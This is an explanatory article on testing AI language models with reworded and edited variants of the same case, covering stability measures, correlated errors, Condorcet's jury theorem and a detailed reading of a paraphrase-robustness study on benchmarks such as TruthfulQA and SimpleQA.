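# Testing AI models on several variants of the same case, and what stable answers say about reliability

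## What it means to test a model on variants of one case

An AI language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to questions and instructions. Researchers usually test one on a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. The model gets each question once, in one wording, and its score is the share it answers correctly. To test a model on variants, the tester instead writes several versions of each question, gives the model all of them, and checks whether its answer stays the same.

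Take an invented example. A shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery and uses a model to sort the requests. A kettle arrived on 3 March and the customer asked to return it on 28 March, 25 days later, so the right decision is yes. The tester words the request in four ways:

1. "The kettle arrived on 3 March. The customer asked to return it on 28 March. We accept returns within 30 days of delivery. Do we accept this one?"
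2. "Our return period runs for 30 days from delivery. Does it cover a kettle that arrived on 3 March, if the customer asked to return it on 28 March?"
3. "hi, my kettle came 3 March, asked to send it back 28 March, you take stuff back for 30 days after it turns up, so can I return it?"
4. "Item: kettle. Delivery: 3 March. Return request: 28 March. Return period: 30 days from delivery. Accept?"

The model answers yes to wordings 1, 2 and 4, and no to wording 3. The kettle's return is one case, and each wording is a variant of it. A benchmark with only wording 1 would record a success, and one with only wording 3 would record a failure, but neither would show that the result depended on the phrasing.

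Testing a model on variants of one case borrows from experimental science the repeated-measures design, in which researchers measure the same unit under several conditions. Montoya (2018), in *Moderation analysis in two-instance repeated measures designs*, gives the example of people who read a sad story and a happy one and rate how likely they would be to help the main character. Some people are more willing to help than others, so if one group read the sad story and another read the happy one, those differences would blur the comparison. When everybody reads both, each person serves as their own control. Test cases also differ, since some are hard in any wording. A tester who gave casual wordings to one batch of requests and formal wordings to another could not tell whether the style or the requests themselves caused a difference in scores.

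Montoya names two assumptions behind the design. The first measurement must not affect the second, which is a concern with people because they remember the first story. With a model, the tester can start a new conversation for each variant so that no earlier answer is in the context. The result must also not depend on when the measurement takes place. This condition fails if a company updates its model halfway through a test.

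### Three kinds of variant

All four kettle wordings are same-answer variants because their differences should not change the correct decision. A changed-answer variant contains a small edit that should reverse it. If the customer's request moves from 28 March to 28 April, 56 days have passed and the answer becomes no. Negating the question should also reverse the answer. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark built partly on customer-service messages, includes questions about whether the customer is angry and whether the customer is calm.

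A stress variant keeps the correct answer the same and adds pressure. The customer might mention that a manager has already said the request came too late, or the tester might respond to a correct "yes" by arguing for "no". *Who Flips?* (2026) uses the second method to measure how often models abandon a correct answer after reading a coherent argument for a wrong one.

If a test contains only variants with the same correct answer, a program that always prints "yes" will be perfectly stable without reading any of them. The 28 April version catches such a program because its correct answer is different.

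Researchers in language processing were using both kinds of variant by 2020. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method and software tool that calls same-answer variants "invariance tests" and changed-answer variants "directional expectation tests". The idea came from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where a tester who does not know a program's correct output checks whether two outputs relate to each other as they should. Such checks work on text that nobody has labelled. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, Google's commercial service for rating the tone of a text changed its rating on 20.8% of them. When they added phrases such as "You are lame", the service rated 34.6% of the tweets as noticeably more positive. In another test, a reading-comprehension model gave the ideal "duty" of a Newcomen engine,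 an early steam engine, as 7 million, but changed its answer to 5 million when the question misspelled the word as "udty". Those systems date from 2019 and are weak evidence about current models, but the division into two kinds of test is still used.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, focused on changed-answer variants. Experts made small edits by hand to items from ten existing test sets, and most of the edits changed the right answer. The experts did not look at any model's output while editing, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's weaknesses. Linguists had long used the same device, which they call a "minimal pair": two words that differ in one sound and therefore in meaning. Model scores fell on all ten test sets, including from 79.9 to 54.2 on DROP, a reading test that calls for counting and arithmetic.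 When the researchers tried four of the test sets themselves, their own scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder for everyone.

One of the ten systems was a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase after "talks" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser had scored 95.7% on a standard test, yet it got both sentences in such a pair right only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues found that it almost never changed its reading in response to the words after "with", so testing it only on rewordings that keep the same correct answer could have missed this failure and made the parser look stable.

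Language models show something similar. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) altered the descriptions of 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a public practice site, and ran the programs that models wrote from them against the original tests. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed in 85% of cases with up to 90% of the prompt removed, when the descriptive name of the required function was left in place. When the edit reversed the task, for instance from "max" to "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing the old tests. Even that figure overstates how often the models adapted, because a broken program would also have failed the old tests and been counted as adapted. The models most likely recognised a familiar problem and wrote out its familiar solution.

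A test can vary both the evidence in a case and its wording. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026), a study of automated job interviews, used nine synthetic answers for each scenario. Three showed competence, three showed poor practice and three gave too little information to tell. Each group had one answer in standard wording, one in conversational wording and one in concise wording. A sound evaluator would change its recommendation when the evidence changed, but not when only the wording did.

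### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

If the tester sends wording 3 to the model again and gets a yes, the wording may not have caused the earlier no. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. The tester has to separate this variation from the effect of rewording.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies two kinds of reliability from psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, to language models. Test-retest reliability is consistency when an identical prompt is repeated under the same settings. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that have the same meaning but differ in wording or layout.

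*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) switches off the model's randomness by having it take the most probable next word at every step, and attributes any remaining difference between paraphrases to the wording. Lin is less trusting of this approach, because tiny rounding differences in the computation, changes to a provider's equipment and unannounced model updates can still alter an answer. Repeating the same prompt takes little effort and shows whether the answer changes even when the wording doesn't.

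*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) shows why a test of variants should also include exact repeats. The researchers gave three leading models written clinical cases with two possible courses of action, and ran each version ten times. On exact repeats, 3% of decisions departed from the model's usual choice. On paraphrases, the average was below 9%, and a statistical test could not distinguish this from the rate on repeats, though that does not prove that wording has no effect. Without the repeats, a reader would have attributed all the variation on paraphrases to wording. As a control, the researchers also reversed the patient's values, so that someone who had preferred treatment A now preferred B, to check whether the decision changed when it should.

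People do not answer two forms of a questionnaire identically, so a model's consistency should be judged partly by comparison with theirs. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) made this comparison on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, and found most models acceptably consistent across alternate forms. Models were much less consistent under a different change to the prompt that also kept the meaning the same. Consistency should have been close to 1, but for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it was 0.28 on the racism questionnaire.

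In measurement theory, "reliability" means only that repeated measurements agree. In ordinary speech, a reliable system is one that people can depend on, so it must also be right. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that reliability limits how much validity a researcher can demonstrate. High reliability does not, however, guarantee any minimum level of validity.

### The measures on a small table

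The shop's tester now runs four requests, each in four wordings. A 1 marks a correct decision and a 0 a wrong one.

| Case | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kettle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toaster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Five measures of the same sixteen decisions give results from 25% to 75%.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
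|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first wording | Cases right on wording 1 | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Mean accuracy | Right decisions among all sixteen | 9 of 16, 56% |
| All-variant accuracy | Cases right on every wording | 1 of 4, 25% |
| Any-variant accuracy | Cases right on at least one wording | 3 of 4, 75% |
| Decision stability | Cases with the same decision on every wording, right or wrong | 2 of 4, 50% |

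The model's answers are stable in two cases, the lamp and the toaster, but it is wrong about the toaster every time. Say the customer ordered the toaster on 1 March, received it on 10 March and asked to return it on 5 April. That is 26 days after delivery, so the shop should accept the return. The model counts 35 days from the order and refuses. Every wording contains the same dates, so the model makes the same mistake each time.

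Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, define nearly the same set of measures. They call all-variant accuracy "reliable capability" and any-variant accuracy "latent capability", arguing that a model which produces the right answer even once, out of thousands of possible answers, must have the knowledge somewhere. That argument is reasonable for the open questions they studied, but it fails for yes/no decisions, where four coin tosses would give at least one right answer 94% of the time. Two right decisions and two wrong ones, as in the coat case, could easily come from guessing. Both measures also depend on the number of variants. Adding a fifth wording can lower all-variant accuracy but never raise it, and can raise any-variant accuracy but never lower it, so figures from studies with different numbers of variants are not directly comparable.

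Flip rate, the share of decisions that change between two versions, needs even more care because it depends on which wordings are compared and how changes are counted. Between wordings 1 and 3, the kettle goes from right to wrong and the coat from wrong to right, so the flip rate is 50% even though accuracy stays at 50%. Between wordings 1 and 4, the flip rate is zero. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase gets a different answer from the original, which gives 50% on this table. Comparing every wording with every other gives 7 changes in 24 pairs, or 29%. In *PSF-Med*, both counts ranked the models in the same order on 500 questions, but the two rates are not interchangeable. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* instead measures the share of answers that match the most common answer to each case. The model in the table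 scores 81% on that measure, which sounds much better than its decision stability of 50%.

### What the evidence has to settle

Testing a single wording doesn't show how often a model's answers change when the question is rephrased. *SecJev* (2026), a study of decision models for computer security, includes a real counterpart to wordings 1 and 3. On one task, a model gave the same answer to a question and its paraphrase only 77% of the time, although its accuracy changed by just one point. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in six wordings, and on average 15 to 30% of the questions received two or more different answers.

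A stable answer can still be wrong, as the toaster example shows. *SecJev* therefore reports how often both answers in a pair are correct, which separates stable right answers from stable mistakes. A shop that uses a model on new requests has no answer key, but it can always give the model two variants of a request. If stable decisions were right much more often than unstable ones, the shop could treat agreement between the two answers as evidence that they are right. Whether stable decisions are more reliable in this way depends on how the model's errors on different variants are related.

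Changing the wording of a case can also change the question, so the variants may not be equivalent. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an example from emergency triage. Models of 4 billion parameters or more sorted patients into categories with at least 97% accuracy, but when asked "Does the patient require immediate care?", five model configurations scored exactly 66.7%. They said yes for every patient who needed resuscitation, which was the intended meaning of "immediate care", but also for most of the merely urgent patients, which is a fair reading of the phrase.

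Whether an edit should change the answer can be a matter of judgement. Alsayed points out that a job may itself require clear communication, so a clumsier wording of the same interview answer can be relevant. Lin cites a test of whether a model can track a character's false belief, on which GPT-4 fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object lay "on" a box instead of "in" it. Lin treats this as a failure under subtle rephrasing, but an object on a box is in plain view, so the edit probably changes what the character knows. That would make it a changed-answer variant, and GPT-4's mistake would be keeping its answer when it should have changed it.

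Checking that paraphrases preserve the question's meaning helps up to a point. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases automatically, then had people judge about 1,250 pairs. The judges agreed with the filter on 92 to 98% of pairs, depending on the test set. But small error rates add up across a set of variants. If 5% of paraphrases changed the question, independently of one another, about a third of sets of eight would contain at least one such paraphrase, and the test would count a model as unstable for answering it correctly.

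## What agreement across variants can imply about correctness

How far the shop can trust answers that agree across wordings depends on how the model's mistakes fall across cases.

### The chance that a unanimous answer is right

Take one case with a yes/no answer and a large supply of same-answer variants. Let p be the share of those variants on which the model is right. Each case has its own p, perhaps close to 1 for the lamp and close to 0 for the toaster. Now pick k variants at random. If the answers are independent once the case is fixed, the model gets all k right with probability p^k and all k wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Only one wrong answer exists, so k wrong answers are also k identical answers. The chance of agreement is therefore:

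p^k + (1 − p)^k

This expression has the same value for p and 1 − p. A case with p = 0.9 gets five identical answers 59% of the time. So does a case with p = 0.1, but there the identical answers are nearly always wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, stress that a user who sees only the answers cannot tell the two cases apart. The expression is U-shaped when plotted against p. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found a similar U when it plotted consistency against accuracy, although each point represented a model's results on a whole test set rather than a single case.

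A user doesn't know p for a new request and has to average over cases. With E[ ] for that average, the share of unanimous answers that are right is:

E[p^k] / (E[p^k] + E[(1 − p)^k])

The model's overall accuracy can replace p, without the averaging, only if every case is equally hard. In that case, five matching answers from a model that is 80% accurate would be right 99.9% of the time.

Three invented models, Even, Fixed and Spread, are each 80% accurate and are tested on five variants of each case. Even has a probability p = 0.8 of answering correctly on every case. Fixed has p = 1 on 80% of cases and p = 0 on the rest. Spread lies between them, with values of p that follow a Beta(0.8, 0.2) distribution, which puts 59% of cases above p = 0.9 and 17% below p = 0.5. Spread's chance of getting all five variants right, E[p^5], is 0.8/1 × 1.8/2 × 2.8/3 × 3.8/4 × 4.8/5, or 0.613. The same product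 starting from 0.2 gives its chance of getting all five wrong, E[(1 − p)^5], which is 0.059.

| Share of cases | Even | Spread | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all 5 variants | 32.8% | 61.3% | 80% |
| Right on 4 | 41.0% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Right on 3 | 20.5% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Right on 2 | 5.1% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Right on 1 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Wrong on all 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 20% |
| **Stable (all 5 agree)** | **33%** | **67%** | **100%** |
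| **Right, among stable cases** | **99.9%** | **91%** | **80%** |

A shop that used Even could act on unanimous answers with almost no checking, but it would have to handle two thirds of its requests some other way. Fixed always gives unanimous answers, so they are right exactly as often as a single answer, and the shop would learn nothing more by asking five times than by asking once.

Rewording exposes only errors that change with the wording, so it misses an error the model makes every time, such as counting the toaster's 30 days from the order date. Cases that are wrong on all five variants account for fewer than 1 in 500 of Even's wrong answers, 30% of Spread's and all of Fixed's. Some real models are also consistent but inaccurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on medical questions, and the most consistent,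 Gemma 2, was also the least accurate, at 33.0 to 43.5%.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which studies models that reason under a limit on output length, also assumes that the probability of success varies across questions. It draws each question's probability from a beta distribution and treats repeated answers to the same question as independent.

### Why more agreement can be worth less

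With only two variants, a user can do without p and without any assumption about independence. Let a be the model's average accuracy over the two variants and A the share of cases on which the two answers agree. Whenever two yes/no answers disagree, exactly one of them is right. So a equals the share of cases with both answers right plus half of the share that disagree, which rearranges to:

share of agreed answers that are right = 1/2 + (2a − 1) / (2A)

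At 80% accuracy, an agreed answer is right 94% of the time if the two answers agree on 68% of cases (Even), 86% if they agree on 84% (Spread), and 80% if they agree on every case (Fixed). For a given accuracy above one half, the more often the two answers agree, the less likely an agreed answer is to be right. This is because the number of wrong answers is the same in each model, so when fewer of them appear in disagreements, more appear in agreements.

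This doesn't mean users should prefer an unstable model. A model that gives the same answer across variants more often may also be more accurate, which would change both terms of the formula. But a high agreement rate reported without an accuracy figure is no reason to trust the answers that stay the same.

### Easy cases and high accuracy both produce agreement

A test set that mixes easy and hard cases produces more agreement than one with the same average accuracy whose cases are all equally hard, even if nothing pushes the model towards repeating a mistake. For two variants, the agreement rate is 1 − 2a(1 − a) + 2V, where a is the average accuracy and V is the variance across cases of p, the model's chance of answering a case correctly. V is zero when all cases are equally hard and grows as their difficulty varies more.

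Suppose that half the cases have p = 0.99 and half have p = 0.61, which again averages to 0.8. Then 52% of cases are stable over five variants, against 33% for Even, and 99% of the stable answers are right. Agreement remains good evidence of correctness because the model is right more often than not on every case. Spread's extra agreement comes partly from cases with p below one half, where the model's usual answer is wrong, and these cases make its unanimous answers less reliable.

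Sasahara and colleagues work out a larger example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If all questions are equally hard, at least two advisers take each side 95% of the time. If each adviser instead has a 51% chance of being right on half the questions and an 89% chance on the other half, that figure falls to 73%. The accuracy of the majority also falls, from 94% to 76%, because extra votes hardly help when each adviser's chance of being right is near 50%.

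Differences between cases account for much of the agreement on wrong answers in real data. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it gave to GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard multiple-choice science questions. The most common answer in a set was wrong 42 to 60% of the time. A calculation that treated all the questions as equally hard predicted that this would happen at most 0.6% of the time in three of the four combinations of model and prompt, and 8.8% in the fourth. The researchers then gave each question its own accuracy and its own popular wrong answers, and drew every answer independently. This reproduced 81 to 93% of their index of agreement in the sets where the most common answer was wrong.

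On AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers, the same method reproduced only 59 to 78%. The rest may come from the prompts, since 53 people collected the answers, each using prompts they had written themselves.

High accuracy also guarantees some stability, whatever the pattern of errors. If a model is 96% accurate on each of five variants, it gets 4% of the cases wrong on each. Even if those errors all fall on different cases, they affect only 20% of the cases, so the model must be right on all five variants for at least 80%. In general, a model with accuracy a on each of k variants must be right on all of them for at least 1 − k(1 − a) of the cases. Independent errors would give 0.96^5, or 82%, so a model with 96% accuracy and 82% decision stability is about as unstable as its accuracy allows. At 80% accuracy the guaranteed minimum for five variants is zero, and 82% stability would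 suggest that the model repeats many of its errors across variants.

### Where the formulas need care

Wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, but with four options they can differ. If Even spread its wrong answers equally over three wrong options, five matching wrong answers would be 81 times rarer than on a yes/no question. The two-variant formula then gives a minimum, because in some disagreements neither answer is right, so more of the right answers must occur where the two answers agree.

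However, models often favour one wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Reasoning at length before answering seems to strengthen this tendency within a single model. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. Where the answers were open-ended, reasoning also cut the number of distinct answers to between 43 and 65% of the number without it. Testers therefore can't assume that an open question protects against unanimous mistakes.

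**A constant answer.** A program that always prints "yes" has p = 1 on every case whose right answer is yes and p = 0 on every other case. If the shop should accept 80% of its requests, this program is Fixed. A good overall figure can also conceal a weaker bias towards yes. With the same mix of requests, a model that is right on 90% of variants when the shop should accept and 40% when it should refuse is right on 80% overall. When its answers to five variants are unanimous, they are right 97% of the time overall, but wrong 88% of the time on requests that the shop should refuse. A tester can detect this bias with changed-answer variants by counting requests to accept and requests to refuse separately.

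**Variants with a shared flaw.** The formula treats the k variants as random draws from all the ways a request might reach the model. If one tool writes all five variants in a formal style, the answers may agree only because the variants are alike, and a customer who types "hi, my kettle came 3 March" may get a different decision. A misleading instruction placed above every variant may also make the answers agree. Both flaws are in the test set, and the tester can remove them by varying more of the input. The misread toaster date, by contrast, belongs to the case and is already included in p.

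### Condorcet's theorem and correlated errors

The arithmetic above is close to a result about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is right with the same probability p above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows. For three jurors it is 3p² − 2p³, so jurors who are each right 80% of the time give a majority that is right about 90% of the time. One model's answers to different variants can be treated as the jurors' votes.

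Jurors' votes can be correlated even if the jurors never talk to each other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that a common cause, such as a misleading witness, is enough, even in a secret ballot. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors typically see one shared body of evidence, and that the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. The same applies to a model's answers to variants of one case, since the variants must contain the same facts.

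A theorem can allow for this by treating the votes as independent only once the shared facts are fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that some sets of facts will then mislead most voters, making them less accurate than a coin toss. Competence on average and independence given the facts are each plausible, but competence on every set of facts is not. With enough voters, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the share of cases whose facts favor the right answer, plus half the share whose facts favor neither answer.

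For variants, that limit is the share of cases with p above one half. A majority vote over five variants raises Even's accuracy from 80% to 94%, and more variants would take it towards 100%. Spread reaches 82% with five variants and cannot pass 83%. Fixed stays at 80%.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) applied the same beta distribution to three model calls that produced trading signals. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent calls of the same accuracy. The correlation between the errors was 0.96, and the paper calculates that the three calls were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent votes. Under the beta distribution, more correlation always lowers the accuracy of a three-vote majority, but other patterns of correlation can raise it. Sasahara and colleagues construct three correlated advisers, each right 70% of the time,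 whose majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for independent advisers.

Repeating a prompt can fail in the same way as rewording it. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) had models predict the effects of policies such as fines at daycare centres. A majority vote over ten repeats raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%. If the errors had been independent, the vote could have reached about 98%. Those models were very close to Fixed. Polling different models may not help either. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also found that different models shared stable wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

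Adding variants can make a unanimous answer less trustworthy. Suppose a model is always wrong on 10% of cases and, on the rest, gets eight variants out of nine right, for 80% accuracy overall. When its answers to two variants match, they are right 86% of the time. That figure falls to 83% with five matching answers, 73% with ten and 46% with twenty. Over twenty variants, the model nearly always gets at least one wrong on a case it usually gets right, while its answers stay unanimous on the cases it always gets wrong. For Spread, the figure rises from 91% with five variants to 94% with ten, because Spread has many cases with p extremely close to 1.

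Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found this effect in police line-ups. They assumed a 1% chance that a line-up was so biased that witnesses would pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect was guilty. If the odds of guilt were even to begin with, no number of unanimous witnesses could bring the probability of guilt to 95%. The researchers connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges condemned him.

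### What data would tell the models apart

Agreement rates alone can't establish that a model's answers are correct. If a model swapped every right answer for the wrong one, its agreement rate would stay the same. Sasahara and colleagues also note that easy cases and shared errors both reduce disagreement, and they leave open whether anyone can tell the two apart without labels (known right answers).

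The user therefore needs a sample of cases with known answers, drawn from the kind of work the model will do, and several variants of each. The most informative count is of cases that are wrong on every variant. Among 200 labelled cases with five variants each, Even would produce about none, Spread about 12 and Fixed about 40. A count of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If a third of cases are stable and right, that limit supports a claim that roughly 96% of stable answers are right, but not the 99.9% expected if errors were independent across variants. With only two variants per case, an accuracy figure from the labelled sample and an agreement rate are enough, and the agreement rate needs no labels.

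A tester has to measure difficulty separately to learn whether errors coincide for other reasons. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did this for a panel of models that graded text. It grouped the items by how much human graders had disagreed, simulated independent votes within each group, and compared the simulated majority with the real one. For a user who only wants to know whether to trust a unanimous answer, how many cases are always wrong matters more than why they are wrong.

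Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave 15 small open models 2,365 school science questions with four options each, in 32 prompt configurations that combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the options, and the presence or absence of two solved examples. A useful summary of such data is the correlation between being right on one variant of a case and being right on another. It is 0 for Even, 0.5 for Spread and 1 for Fixed.

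Li and Ni's estimates of the correlation ranged from 0.04, for two models that were close to guessing, to 0.65. Falcon3-1B, with 76% accuracy and a correlation of 0.51, resembles Spread. Qwen2.5-7B had 96% accuracy and a correlation of 0.65. A beta distribution with those values implies that, across five random configurations, the model would be right every time on 93% of questions and wrong every time on 1.5%. At least 98% of its unanimous answers would then be right, a modest gain over its 96% accuracy. These models are small and date from 2024, and the configurations did not change the text of the questions, so rewording the questions could give other values.

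Li and Ni also estimated each correlation with a beta distribution, and the two estimates agreed to within 0.05 for 14 of the 15 models. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the prompt included the two solved examples. For such a model, a single p per case, averaged over both kinds of prompt, does not describe its behavior on either kind, so a tester should calculate agreement separately for prompts with and without the examples.

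## Rewording experiments and what a single wording hides

Li and Ni varied only the instructions around each question, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks, using the original wording and several paraphrases, and checked how often the result changed. The models wrote their own answers, whereas earlier rewording studies, such as *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had mostly used multiple-choice questions.

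Four of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. Two of the benchmarks test factual knowledge. SimpleQA contains questions about short, often obscure facts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The other two test mathematics, GSM8K with school word problems and MATH-500 with harder competition problems. On the factual sets, a panel of four models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On the mathematical sets, the researchers compared final answers after converting equivalent forms, such as 0.25 and 1/4, to a single form. They switched off the models' randomness throughout.

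### How the researchers made and checked the paraphrases

To keep the paraphrases equivalent to the original question, Faghih and colleagues put each one through several checks:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question, following a hint. Some hints concern structure, such as reordering the clauses or using synonyms. Others set a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.
2. A program discards paraphrases that are too close to the original. It divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and keeps the paraphrase if the result is below 0.8. A ten-word question and an eight-word paraphrase with six words in common score 6/8, or 0.75, so that paraphrase stays.
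3. GPT-4.1-mini reads both texts and answers yes or no to whether they have the same intent and meaning, with no condition added or removed.
4. A smaller model estimates whether each text implies the other, and both estimates must reach 0.75. One direction isn't enough. "The kettle arrived on 3 March in a damaged box" implies "the kettle arrived on 3 March", but the reverse does not hold.

Five people then judged a sample of pairs and agreed with these checks most often on TruthfulQA (98.0%) and least often on GSM8K (92.4%). The human check matters because GPT-4.1-mini wrote and judged the paraphrases and was also one of the 13 models tested.

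The GSM8K figure is low enough to affect the results. Each problem has 8.4 paraphrases on average, so if errors are independent and occur at a rate of 7.6%, about half the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. The scores show some sign of this. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and the two largest Qwen models each answered 94 or 95% of the original problems correctly but averaged 89 or 90% on the paraphrases. Such a uniform drop suggests that every model failed on the same few paraphrases.

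Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, which required a second model to approve each paraphrase as well. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. They report that their conclusions did not change, which is right for the weaker models. The smallest Qwen model's most common result across the paraphrases differed from its original result on 17.7% of problems under the first filter and on 18.8% with GPT-5 as the second judge. But the share of problems with such a difference fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Faulty paraphrases probably caused a good part of the small amount of instability that strong models showed on school mathematics.

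### How the average hides the changes

Mean accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. Results on individual questions were less stable. The most common result across a question's paraphrases differed from the original result on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained at least two different results.

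GPT-4.1's performance on SimpleQA shows how both can be true. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Most common result right | Most common result not right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on the original wording** | 353 | 45 | 398 |
| **Not right on the original wording** | 46 | 596 | 642 |
| **Total** | 399 | 641 | 1,040 |

GPT-4.1 lost 45 right answers and gained 46, so its accuracy rose only from 38.3% to 38.4%, a net change of one question, even though the outcome changed on 91. Offsetting changes may do little harm to someone who compares models by their scores, but a user whose question goes from right to wrong still gets a wrong answer, even if the model now answers someone else's question correctly.

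Benchmark questions are public, and a model may have memorised the answers together with their published wording. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation would make models lose right answers under rewording but would not make them gain any. The gains therefore count against memorisation as an explanation of the losses, though it may still explain some of them.

Some of the changes in these figures don't involve a right answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's most common result differed from its original one on 145 questions, or 13.9%. On 54 of these, it switched between giving a wrong answer and giving none. The Qwen-3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had one of the highest rates of change in the study, 23.1% on TruthfulQA, yet its accuracy was 16.9% both before and after. It lost 22 right answers, gained 22, and moved between wrong and not attempted on another 45 questions. Those moves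 matter too, because a wrong answer is usually worse for a user than an honest "I don't know", but they mean that the 23.1% does not measure how often right answers became wrong.

The labels understate instability in another respect, because two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect". A model that named a new wrong city in reply to every paraphrase would look perfectly stable. For the mathematical sets, Faghih and colleagues also compared the answers themselves. The smallest Qwen-3 model got the same verdict, right or wrong, on an average of 84% of the wordings of a GSM8K problem, but gave the same number on only 67%. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 95% and 94%, a smaller gap because the model was rarely wrong and so had few wrong answers that could differ.

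### Right on every wording, or only on some

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answered every variant correctly for 58.5% of questions and at least one variant correctly for 85.7%. So for about 27% of questions, whether it was right depended on the wording, and for about 14% it was wrong on every variant.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | All-variant accuracy | Any-variant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
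| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen-3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7% | 16.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 7.6% | 31.0% |

The gap is widest for models of middling accuracy, partly because a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong has little room for one. Errors are also far from independent across wordings. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.7% over the TruthfulQA paraphrases. If it had that same chance on every question, independently for each wording, it would get all five variants right only 22% of the time. It actually did so 58.5% of the time, so it looks more like Spread, the invented model whose chance of success varies widely between cases, than like Even. The paper gives two conflicting versions of all-variant accuracy for the two mathematical sets (70.0%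 and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K), so the comparison is safest on the factual sets.

Faghih and colleagues argue that one right answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but a user cannot tell which paraphrase will produce that answer. Taking a majority vote across paraphrases did not solve this problem. It lowered accuracy from 76.3% on the original wording to 75.1% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, and from 19.8% to 16.3% for GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

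### Model size and reasoning

The six Qwen-3 models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each can run in a reasoning mode. On average across the four benchmarks, larger models were more accurate and more stable, and reasoning mode improved both further.

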